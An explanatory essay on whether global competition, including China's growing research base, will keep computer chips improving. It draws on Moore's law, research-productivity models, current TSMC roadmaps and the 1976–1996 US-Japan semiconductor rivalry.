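# Will global competition keep computers improving, and what does China's growing research base change?

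## The forecast that rivalry would keep computers improving

Computer chips have improved quickly for more than sixty years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. People call this Moore's law, though it describes what companies have achieved, not a law of nature. To keep it going, chipmakers introduce a new process generation every few years. Each generation is a manufacturing technology, with a name such as 5 nm or 2 nm, that fits more transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's arithmetic) into the same area.

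Many forecasters of artificial intelligence have expected computers to keep improving because of competition. Firms that stop improving lose customers to firms that continue, and countries that fall behind in computing lose commercial and military ground. By this reasoning, more rivals make continued improvement more likely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). To estimate when computers would match the processing power of the human brain, he extended Moore's law into the future. He wrote that the industry would go on investing "as long as there is a competitive pressure and profits to be made", and he also mentioned consumer demand for better machines and military demand for smarter ones. But strong competition can also lower prices and therefore profits, which pay for much of the industry's research.

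Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. The industry's spending on chip research had grown to $20 to $30 billion a year, and he thought this growth must level off some day, after which progress might slow. It has not levelled off yet. American chip firms alone spent $56.2 billion on research and development in 2024, according to *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Consumer prices roughly doubled between the two estimates, so the real increase is smaller than it looks, but the American figure also leaves out every firm in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Europe and China.

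In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on the long-term risks of AI, extended the argument to new economic powers. They noted in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* that the world's scientific output had grown by a third between 2002 and 2007, and that much of the growth came from China and India. But they worried about the quality of research there, and they listed an end to Moore's law among the things that could slow AI down.

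Muehlhauser and Salamon's figure covers papers in every field, so the growth it describes will improve computers only if several other conditions hold. Some of the new researchers have to work on chips. Their work has to improve on the best performance or manufacturing process anyone has achieved so far, but much of it may be catch-up research that reproduces what others can already do. The extra effort also has to more than offset any fall in what each researcher achieves. China now publishes more scientific papers than any other country, so they were right about the volume, but it is still unclear whether the other conditions will be met.

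### The 2012 dispute over fragile progress

In the same year the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made nearly the opposite case in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), arguing that governments could probably delay some forms of AI by regulating chip factories, if they agreed to, because progress depends on a few very expensive plants. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010. Gwern later added a 2017 estimate of $20 billion for the next plant of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. As costs rose, the number of manufacturers fell from twenty at the 130 nm generation to five at 22/20 nm. Production is now so concentrated that small accidents have large effects. In December 2010 a voltage dip of about 0.07 seconds at one Toshiba plant cut that quarter's world output of flash memory by about 7.5 percent.

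Gwern's best evidence comes from hard drives. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit an area with about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. The price of storage had been halving roughly every year, but by the following March it had doubled. Prices in 2013 were still well above the old trend, although one reader had objected that the disruption was temporary and saw no reason to expect this. The storage company Backblaze, whose records Gwern quotes, did not get back to its September 2011 cost per gigabyte until September 2013. After that, the decline was slower than before the floods, at 26 percent over the two years to January 2017 compared with 45 percent over the two years to January 2011.

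The flood is unlikely to explain a slowdown that was still going five years later. Gwern pointed to mergers that had left only three drive makers, with less pressure to undercut each other. But buyers were also moving from desktop computers to tablets, and improvements may have been getting harder to find, which could itself have caused the mergers. Weaker rivalry, changing demand and physical limits are all consistent with the slowdown, and this episode doesn't show which explanation is right.

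Other readers doubted that governments would ever deliberately slow chips down. They argued that any country that gave up better chips would give the others an advantage, so the main producers would never agree to it, and if they somehow did, China would go ahead on its own. Gwern's essay had already called Chinese consent a remote possibility, since economic growth is the chief mandate of China's government, but Gwern disputed how far China could get alone. The architect of Loongson, a Chinese processor, had projected parity with Intel by about 2031. Gwern asked how many decades it would take if China had no foreign suppliers for any of the hundreds or thousands of specialised steps in making a chip. Something close to that experiment has been under way since October 2022, when the United States imposed export controls (government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or know-how to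 other countries) on AI chips bound for China and on the technology for making them.

The two sides also disagreed about what buyers would pay. One reader thought rising factory costs were no great obstacle, because customers would pay ten times as much for a computer if nothing cheaper were on sale. Gwern replied that the most expensive Intel processor in a large online shop cost about $1,050, which suggested a price ceiling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that buyers were paying about $30,000 for an Nvidia H100 in 2023. The H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Gwern's ceiling held for people buying home computers but not for companies buying chips for AI.

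The reply most relevant to rivalry was that if factories keep getting more expensive, one company will eventually be left making the most advanced chips, and without rivals it will have little reason to build a better factory. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) later measured the trends that could leave only one manufacturer. The fixed cost of a new process generation was rising by 13 percent a year while the chip market grew by 5 percent. The surviving firms made up the difference by taking over the customers of firms that quit. Between 2002–03 and 2014–16, the number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 to 4, which in an evenly divided market would have raised the average firm's share by 14 percent a year. With only four firms left, share could not keep growing at that rate for long. If the trends continued, the market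 would have room for only one manufacturer by some date between 2026 and 2032. Thompson and Spanuth concluded that manufacturers would have to bring out new generations much more slowly; they did not predict a monopoly.

### What counts as improvement

People on both sides of such disputes often mean different things by progress. Transistor density is the measure closest to what Moore observed. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, from All About Industries, reports a density of around 313 million transistors per square millimetre for a 2 nm process. But density leaves out cost. TSMC's 3 nm technology fits about 56 percent more transistors into the same area than the generation before it, but each wafer (the silicon disc that chips are cut from) costs about 35 percent more. A dollar therefore buys only about 15 percent more transistors, which industry analysts at SemiAnalysis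 called the weakest gain for a major process in more than fifty years.

Bostrom had seen that this could happen. He proposed restating Moore's law as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, now called price-performance, and warned in a postscript of 2000 that this measure and chip density might diverge.

Energy efficiency, or computation per unit of electricity, matters to anyone whose battery or data centre has limited power. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, reports that the best AI hardware improves by 40% a year on this measure.

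Total installed computing power is the broadest measure, and analysts usually infer it from sales. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while their price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year.

Higher spending explains most of the gap between those two rates. Epoch AI's sales data cover 24 kinds of accelerator. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on them rose from about $3.8 billion to about $60 billion in constant dollars, roughly sixteen-fold. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period. Together, these increases produced a forty-fold rise in the computing power sold per quarter, a total that considerably overstates the chipmakers' progress. Up to the middle of 2024, performance per dollar rose by only about 6 percent a year,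 during a buying boom.

Price-performance can also mislead because it depends on the seller's profit as well as the technology. Most of this spending went to Nvidia, which earns high margins. Google has its own accelerators made and gets them at close to production cost. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, the TPU v6e, delivers about 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but warns that it prices the two chips differently, which makes Google's look better. So a new competitor could make computing cheaper by forcing Nvidia to cut its prices, even if no one built a better chip.

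### Five views of what drives progress

Bostrom's forecast assumes that rivalry drives progress, which can be checked against history. If it does, established firms should spend more on research and the best technology should improve faster when a strong challenger enters a market, and both should slow when the challenger fades. The same should hold for states, and Gwern offers some support for this, noting that American governments subsidised chip research in part because they saw computing as a major advantage over the Soviet Union.

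Thompson and Spanuth put more weight on buyers. Each improvement in processors attracted new users, whose purchases paid for the next improvement. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and new factories in a decade. Slow improvement can also reduce the money available for the next generation, because people keep their machines for longer. In 2016 Intel's chief executive said that people were typically replacing their PCs every five or six years instead of every four. If demand matters most, research and progress should follow sales even when there is only one seller, and competing firms would struggle to improve their chips in a stagnant market.

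An older argument, usually associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is that large, secure firms innovate best because they can afford to. *Moore's Law Under Attack*, a report by ITIF, applies a version of this argument to China. According to the South China Morning Post's summary, chipmakers need the profits from one generation of chips to fund the next, and subsidised Chinese firms have taken market share from American companies, which have then invested less in research than they otherwise would. This is close to the reverse of Bostrom's forecast. It implies that research cuts should follow a price war, and that China's arrival could slow progress at the frontier even while making chips cheaper.

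Some writers think competition matters less than physics and cost. In a 2011 paper quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, Rupp and Selberherr assumed that the cost of a factory can rise at its historical rate only until it reaches a certain fraction of the world's annual economic output. After that, factory costs can rise no faster than the world economy, so the number of transistors on a chip also grows more slowly. If the ceiling is 0.01 percent of world output, the slowdown starts in 2015; if it is 0.03 percent, the slowdown starts around 2025. Nobody knows the true ceiling, but a $20 billion factory in 2017 came to about 0.025 percent of world output, so the industry has already passed the lower one. Even with the ceiling unknown, this view implies that a slowdown should reach all the leading producers at about the same time, however many competitors they have.

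The remaining view is that a divided world wastes effort. Competing companies can still share suppliers, customers and published research, but blocs that cut each other off have to repeat each other's work and sell to smaller markets. In the most extreme scenario ITIF has modelled, which goes well beyond present policy, American chip firms lose all their revenue from China, about $77 billion a year. Since they put 17.7 percent of their revenue into research and development, that spending falls by about $14 billion, or a quarter. *Collateral Damage*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a worst case in which lower sales reduce research, which makes the products less competitive and lowers sales again. It also cites a New York Fed finding that capital spending at the affected American firms has stayed stable, so this cycle had not started, at least in their spending on plant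 and equipment.

ITIF's calculation covers American research, so it does not show that total research worldwide would fall. In ITIF's model, the whole $77 billion goes to firms in other countries, including about $21 billion to South Korean companies and $9 billion to Chinese ones. Those firms also do research, and if they reinvested at the American rate, the world total would not change. Computers would improve more slowly only if the money achieved less there, either because those firms put a smaller share of it into research or because they spent it rediscovering what American engineers already know. If duplication were that large, research budgets should rise on both sides without computers improving any faster.

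## How fast hardware is improving and how much research that takes

How much extra research would speed up computers depends on how much work each improvement now takes. AI accelerators are still getting better quickly, but the transistors inside them are barely getting denser and may no longer be getting cheaper.

### Which rates have slowed

Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Most of the gain came in 2025, when buyers got 91 percent more performance per dollar than in 2024 because spending moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The gain from 2023 to 2024 was 23 percent. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a slower pace over a longer period, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or growing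 32 percent a year. Improvement has clearly not slowed, but three years that include one big jump are too few to establish that it has sped up.

Performance per chip has grown faster still, by about 60 percent a year since 2015. Some of that growth came from a trick that is nearly used up. AI models work well with imprecise numbers, so chipmakers went from storing each number in 32 bits to storing it in 8 or 4, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed. There is little room to go below 4 bits. With precision held at 16 bits, Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found growth of only about 35 percent a year. (Epoch AI's price-performance figure mostly avoids this problem, since it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits.)

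Energy efficiency is improving by roughly a third a year. Epoch AI's overview repeats Rahman's earlier figure of 40 percent, but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to 29 percent. In its example, Nvidia's 2024 B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the 2020 A100, which implies 32 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured whole supercomputers and found 34 percent, almost all of it from better chips.

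All of these figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, which can be a poor guide to the performance a buyer gets. A language model must fetch its active parameters from memory to produce each word, so the arithmetic units often sit idle while data arrives. From Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin generation, peak low-precision arithmetic rose at least 56-fold but memory bandwidth rose only 11-fold, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing. Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports results from a new index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw capacity became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

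Transistor density is improving more slowly than it used to. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm, each new process generation once cut the smallest printable feature by 30 percent, which halved the area of a circuit and so doubled density. The cost of a transistor fell by 20 to 30 percent a year. TSMC's 2 nm process entered mass production at the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). Its next full step, A14, is due in 2028 and offers only 1.2 times the density on a typical mix of circuits, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports. A slightly smaller version, A13, adds another 6 percent in 2029. Together, these two steps would raise density by about 27 percent in four years or a little less. At that pace, density would double in about eleven years.

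| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| AI chip performance, since 2015 | 60% | 1.5 years |
| AI chip performance at fixed 16-bit precision | about 35% | 2.3 years |
| AI chip energy efficiency | 29–40% | 2–2.7 years |
| Transistor density under Moore's law | 41% | 2 years |
| Transistor density, TSMC's plans for 2025–2029 | 6–7% | about 11 years |

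Estimates differ on when the cost per transistor stopped falling. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented data in which it has been flat since the 28 nm generation of about 2012, while SemiAnalysis still found a modest improvement at 3 nm. At 2 nm the cost seems to have risen. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki relays press reports that a 2 nm wafer costs $30,000 or more, against about $20,000 at 3 nm. The website Live in the Future, which also relays Shah's data, calculates that a 50 percent rise in price and a 23 percent gain in density make each transistor 22 percent more expensive. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, from the consultancy Creative Strategies, models a large AI chip, allowing for defects and for circuits that don't reach peak density. It puts the cost of a billion transistors at about $5.40 at 5 nm and roughly $11 at A16, the successor to 2 nm for data-centre chips.

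All of these numbers are uncertain. Wafer prices include TSMC's profit, so some of the increase may reflect a lack of rivals rather than harder manufacturing. But if transistors have stopped getting cheaper, the recent gains in AI chips must come from something else. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of the same TSMC 4 nm technology as the H100, yet Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 delivers about 1.75 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the GB300 about 2.3 times as much. Those gains came from better design, packaging and pricing.

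### Heat, wires and the cost of factories

Until about 2005, smaller transistors were also faster and needed no extra power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), times the square of the voltage, times the number of times it switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage by the same proportion, they can run the transistor about 1.4 times as fast while it uses half the power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip gives off as much heat as before.

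The voltage could not keep falling, because below a certain point a transistor no longer turns off properly and leaks current even when idle. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else in the calculation shrinks, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. Chipmakers responded by no longer relying on higher clock speeds. Desktop processors sped up more than a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, from about 33 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz, but the fastest now run at only about 6 gigahertz.

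Thinner wires made the problem worse. They have more resistance, so signals along them don't speed up when the transistors at either end do. In the narrowest copper wires, electrons also scatter off the walls, which raises the resistance further. Moving a number across a chip can now take more time and energy than doing arithmetic on it.

Designers got round these limits by using the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, and later to build AI accelerators, which do one kind of arithmetic many thousands of times in parallel. Intel's processors still improved by 29 percent a year between 2004 and 2013, according to figures quoted in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). But these designs help only with work that can be split into parallel pieces, and each specialised design gives a one-time gain.

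Transistors have since become harder to shrink. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, explains that the gate, the part of a transistor that turns the current on and off, is approaching atomic dimensions, and that transistors with the usual structure switch badly when the gate is below a certain width. Printing such small features also takes special ultraviolet light and sometimes several exposures for one layer, which raises production costs. Kressel reported that industry sources expected density to double over the following ten years instead of two, which is close to what TSMC now plans.

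The factories get more expensive too. Moore credited Arthur Rock, an Intel board member, with observing that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. The factory costs that Gwern collected doubled about every five years. TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on plant and equipment, and often more than 40 to 60 percent once research is included, according to the blog Conversable Economist's summary of an article by Albrecht, Manne, Teece and Zúñiga (2025). Few companies can sustain that spending. GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still develop them.

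Competition has not necessarily disappeared from the industry as a whole. Albrecht and colleagues point out that independent factories such as TSMC's spread their costs over many customers, which let companies like Nvidia design chips without owning a plant. Very few companies now make the most advanced chips, but quite a lot design chips. The rates in the table show that progress has slowed in manufacturing but not in design. Physics explains this difference at least as well as rivalry does, since manufacturers have to build features a few atoms wide and designers don't.

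### What chipmakers plan for the 2030s

The 2 nm generation already uses a new kind of transistor. Its gate surrounds a stack of thin horizontal nanosheets instead of covering three sides of a silicon fin, which gives it better control and reduces leakage. TSMC's A16 process will next change the wiring by moving the power supply to the back of the chip, leaving the front free for signals. Tom's Hardware puts the gain at 8 to 10 percent in speed and 7 to 10 percent in density. TSMC had planned A16 for 2026 but now expects volume production in 2027, a change it attributes to its customers' schedules.

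TSMC has also split its roadmap, with a cheap, compatible improvement every year for phone makers and a bigger, more expensive one every two years for makers of AI chips. None of TSMC's processes planned through 2029 needs the newest and most expensive lithography machines, although Intel plans to start using them in 2027 or 2028.

The larger gains are supposed to come from putting more silicon into one package. Engineers measure packages in reticles, the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC (2026) is making 5.5-reticle packages and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large computing chips and twenty stacks of fast memory, if customers can get the memory. For 2029 it plans a 40-reticle system and A14 chips stacked directly on top of each other, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as stacked 2 nm chips. It is also moving optical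 links into the package this year, which it says doubles power efficiency and cuts delays to a tenth of those with a plug-in module on the circuit board.

Larger packages create problems because their materials expand at different rates as they heat up. Ian Cutress, an analyst quoted in a Reuters story on SemiWiki, said that large packages can bend and crack, that this had affected Nvidia's Rubin, and that TSMC was not directly addressing how it would solve the problem. Cost is also a limit, because the buyer of a package with ten computing chips pays for roughly ten chips' worth of silicon. Packaging makes a system cheaper to run by shortening the distance data travels, but it doesn't give customers twice the transistors for about the same money, as each new generation of chips once did.

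The leading idea for the longer term is the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which stacks the two types of transistor that logic circuits now place side by side. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have all built experimental versions. The roadmap of Imec, a Belgian research centre, puts CFETs in the 2030s, followed by transistors with channels only a few atoms thick. Stacking each pair is a one-time gain that can at most halve its area. After that, the industry would have to stack more layers, and each layer adds manufacturing steps and heat.

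### How much research Moore's law took

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) made the standard measurement of the research behind Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which covers 1971 to 2014. They measured research output as the growth rate of chip density, which they treated as constant at 35 percent a year. (This is the same doubling every two years that the table gives as 41 percent, but compounded continuously instead of annually.) For the input, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then divided the total by the average wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

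Research effort on this measure rose eighteen-fold over 43 years while the growth rate stayed the same. Research productivity, the improvement obtained per unit of effort, therefore fell by a factor of eighteen, or an average of 6.8 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues kept the headline figure when the *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2020.

Deciding which research spending to count is difficult. Intel did a great deal of research that had nothing to do with transistor density, and the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. Bloom and colleagues used such shares to adjust each company's spending. Their narrowest count gives an eightfold fall in research productivity, and their widest gives a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but that figure is misleading because Intel did only 0.4 percent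 of the industry's research in 1971 and could use what everyone else had learned.

The blog Nintil tested the suspicion that Intel's inefficiency was driving the whole result by keeping only TSMC and the equipment suppliers, which don't design chips and so should be spending mainly on making circuits smaller. Their research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. This is less than the eighteenfold rise in the original estimate, but it took less than half the time, so research productivity fell faster, by about 10 percent a year.

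A broader criticism is that ideas aren't getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research was increasing. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay about an earlier version of that work, adds that companies now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. It concludes that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. This may well be right about the economy, but it explains little about chips, because anyone can measure a processor's density and buyers eagerly adopted each new generation. If chip companies now get more patents per research dollar but no greater gains in density, patents have become a worse guide to progress in density.

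Others object to measuring progress in percentages. An OECD essay illustrates this with American corn, where steady research added 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields rose, the annual gain shrank from 1.5 percent to 1.0 percent, so Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling productivity, while their critics see constant returns. By the critics' standard, chip researchers became vastly more productive, because a doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than a doubling in 1971. But percentages matter for forecasting computing power, because Moore's law and the predictions that AI forecasters built on it are about doublings.

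### What happens when research stops growing

Bloom and colleagues suggest a simple model that fits these facts. In plain notation it is

g = a × S × A^(−b)

where g is the rate of improvement, S is research effort, A is the density reached so far and a is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly improvement gets harder as chips get better. If b were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep density growing at the same rate forever. When b is positive, effort has to grow to keep g constant, and b equals the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of density. For chips that is about 7 divided by 35, or 0.2.

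This value is low compared with the figure of more than 3 that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy as a whole. Productivity in chip research fell quickly because the industry advanced quickly, not because each doubling was unusually hard to get. Demand for better chips was strong enough to pay for ever more researchers, and those researchers used up the easier improvements.

Now suppose that effort stops growing while g is 35 percent. Solving the equation gives a rate after t years of

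g(t) = 0.35 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × t)

After ten years the denominator is 1.7, growth has fallen to about 21 percent a year, and the doubling time has risen from 2 years to about 3.4. Density has risen 14-fold over the decade instead of 33-fold, even though no staff or budgets have been cut.

The same equation shows what happens if effort suddenly doubles, say because a new rival enters with as many researchers as everyone else combined.

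| Research effort | Growth at once | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 7% a year | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Stops growing | 35% | 21% | 15% |
| Doubles, then keeps growing 7% a year | 70% | 47% | 40% |
| Doubles, then stops growing | 70% | 29% | 18% |

A one-time doubling of research effort gives growth a large but temporary boost. If effort then stays flat, growth is back to 35 percent after about seven years and keeps falling. If effort resumes its usual growth, the boost fades more slowly, and density ends up permanently about ten years ahead of the old schedule, because effort would have taken that long to double anyway. In the long run, the size of China's research force therefore matters less than whether the world's combined research force keeps growing. Only work at the frontier counts as S, so catch-up research adds nothing to it, however expensive it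 is.

The exact value of b makes only a moderate difference. Bloom and colleagues' narrowest and widest counts of spending imply values of about 0.14 and 0.22, and Nintil's figures for TSMC and its suppliers imply about 0.3. Across that range, ten years without growth in effort would lower g from 35 percent to between 17 and 24 percent.

A more doubtful assumption is that twice the researchers make twice the progress in a given year. Researchers may get in each other's way or solve the same problem twice. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. Bloom and colleagues reran their numbers with effort raised to the power of 0.75 and still found that productivity in chip research fell by 5.1 percent a year. At that exponent, suddenly doubling effort would lift growth from 35 percent to about 59 percent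 instead of 70. Secretive rivals probably duplicate more work than one company of the same total size would, so a new competitor could raise growth by even less.

The most serious problem is that the model no longer fits transistor density. With b at 0.2, density growth should have slowed to 6 or 7 percent a year only if research effort had collapsed, and the American industry's $56 billion research budget shows no sign of that. Probably b has risen steeply as transistors approach atomic size, and researchers have also moved to design and packaging, where there is more left to gain. The numbers in the table therefore describe how chips improved up to 2014, and are too optimistic as a forecast for transistors. Buyers care about price-performance, but nobody has a similarly long record of the research behind it.

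### Could AI do the extra research?

If the number of human researchers can't grow fast enough, AI might supply the growth in research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how to calculate that growth for research on AI algorithms. It is the average of the growth in human researchers, in computing power for experiments and in computing power that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending.

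Applied to chips, the method gives a surprisingly low requirement for AI spending. Suppose a chip company freezes its budget and staff and spends a sixth of the budget on AI computing. If each dollar buys 49 percent more computing every year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, total effort grows by almost 7 percent a year, which is about what Moore's law needed. This example is hypothetical, and it contains a feedback loop because chip research helps make computing cheaper. Nintil asks more generally why problems should get harder faster than the tools for solving them improve.

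The calculation assumes, though, that computing power can keep substituting for everything else the company spends money on, which is doubtful in chip manufacturing. A test wafer takes months to go through hundreds of steps in a factory that costs billions, and an AI system that proposes ideas a thousand times faster still has to wait for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats experiments as a possible bottleneck even for algorithms, where an experiment is a computer run, and calls for AI companies to publish data that would show how much this bottleneck slows progress.

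The best-known results are in design, which has fewer such delays. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange the components of several generations of its TPU accelerators. Academic researchers who tried to reproduce its original results found that conventional software often did as well, but Google disputes their comparison. In 2025 another Google system, AlphaEvolve, found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the simplified circuit in an upcoming TPU. These are useful savings on single tasks, but neither result measures how much faster a whole chip project goes, which is the figure needed for the model.

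When TSMC published its current roadmap in April 2026, its engineers and customers already had capable AI tools, yet the roadmap includes only a 20 percent gain in density in 2028. This is only weak evidence that AI isn't greatly speeding up process research, because companies settle the main features of a manufacturing process years before production starts. If AI is speeding up that research now, the effect would first appear in the generations after 2029. It should appear sooner in chip design, where a new product can follow within a year or two.

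## Japan's challenge to American chipmakers, 1976–1996

American chipmakers have faced a fast-growing Asian competitor before. Japanese companies' share of the world chip market rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988. If competition between countries makes computers improve faster, research spending should have risen in this period and new generations of chips should have arrived sooner.

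### How Japan took over the memory market

In 1976 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought together five competing companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, to work on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology of putting very large numbers of transistors on one chip. The companies sent researchers to a shared laboratory to study manufacturing techniques in areas where the companies did not compete. The project cost about 73 billion yen over four years, or roughly $300 million at the time, of which the government paid 29 billion yen.

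METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, credits the VLSI project with the rise in Japan's market share and reports that products using the project's results brought in more than 2.2 trillion yen over five years. But Japanese firms had already narrowed the gap considerably by 1976, according to *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980* (Fransman, 2009). Government subsidies to the five companies and the project came to at most 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the companies' sales. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) called MITI's role "wholly exaggerated" and put more weight on finance. Japanese chipmakers often had a large bank as a shareholder, which helped them survive bad years, while American firms struggled with expensive capital, a strong dollar and quality problems.

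Japan reached the frontier of chipmaking quickly. *VLSI in Japan*, an article about developments in 1980 and 1981, already described the country as the world leader in VLSI. Its companies did best in DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the DRAM market fell from 70 to 20 percent, while Japan's rose from under 30 to about 75 percent. North American companies' share of the world market for all chips fell from 57.7 percent in 1980 to 34.9 percent in 1989, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

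Many Americans feared that Japan's lead would be permanent, because chips get cheaper to make with practice. Early in production as many as 90 percent of the chips can be faulty, and with experience that can fall below 10 percent. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested this fear on the quarterly shipments of 32 companies across seven generations of DRAM, from 1974 to 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices, market shares and an estimate of how strongly buyers respond to price. Costs fell by about 20 percent each time a company's experience doubled. On average, they found that

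experience = own output + 0.28 × output of other firms in the same country + 0.32 × output of foreign firms

where each output is the total since production of that generation began. A company therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But rivals made many more chips. A company with 10 percent of world output would have got more than twice as much experience from everyone else's production as from its own. The difference between 0.28 and 0.32 is too small to matter, so knowledge seems to have crossed borders as easily as it spread within them.

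Irwin and Klenow found no sign that Japanese companies learned faster than others. Experience with one generation of chips helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases, so new companies could take the lead. Seven companies entered the market and five left when the 64-kilobit chip replaced the 16-kilobit chip.

Later research only partly supports these findings. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, also found that knowledge crossed borders in another kind of memory chip, but found some evidence of faster learning in Japan and that a lot of learning carried over between chip generations. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* estimates smaller learning effects in DRAM once it accounts for companies making several products. All of this work is about making existing chips more cheaply, so it doesn't show whether competition brought the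 next chip to market sooner.

### The Fifth Generation project and the American reply

In 1982 MITI began a more ambitious project, to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would use many processors at once to reason by logical rules. The government spent more than 50 billion yen on it over ten years. The researchers built working parallel machines and software for them, but found few commercial uses. Ordinary processors were improving so quickly that specialised machines soon lost most of their speed advantage.

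The plan alarmed American officials. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade on artificial intelligence, parallel computers and the chips they needed. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. It made progress on parts of these but fell well short of the machine intelligence it sought, and later moved much of the money to high-performance computing.

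This episode supports the first half of Bostrom's argument, since fear of a foreign rival led to more research. It gives less support to the second half, because both governments paid for computer designs they hoped would make machines intelligent, while the cheap processors that overtook those designs came from companies selling to ordinary customers.

### The 1986 trade agreement

American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell by 8 percent in 1985. The memory chip market shrank by 60 percent. Every American company that sold DRAM to other firms left the business, except Texas Instruments and Micron.

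American chipmakers accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling below cost. Flamm (1993) points out that prices in the two countries had been essentially identical since 1980, so the Japanese were not charging less abroad than at home. Selling below cost can make sense for a company that expects its costs to fall as it gains experience. Japanese companies were losing money too. Weak demand accounted for three quarters of the fall in American firms' revenue in 1985, and lost market share for the rest.

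In 1986 Japan agreed to end the dumping, and the US Commerce Department began setting a minimum chip price for each Japanese company every quarter. In a secret letter, Japan also acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. MITI had no legal power to set prices, so it pressed companies to produce less. When they were slow to comply, President Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods.

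Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* reports that chip prices more than doubled in a little over a year, and quotes Flamm's estimate that this added over $100 to the price of a $600 computer. Recovering demand caused some of the increase. Irwin and Klenow tried to isolate the agreement's effect and found that, for two older generations of DRAM, it was like a 25 percent rise in Japanese companies' costs.

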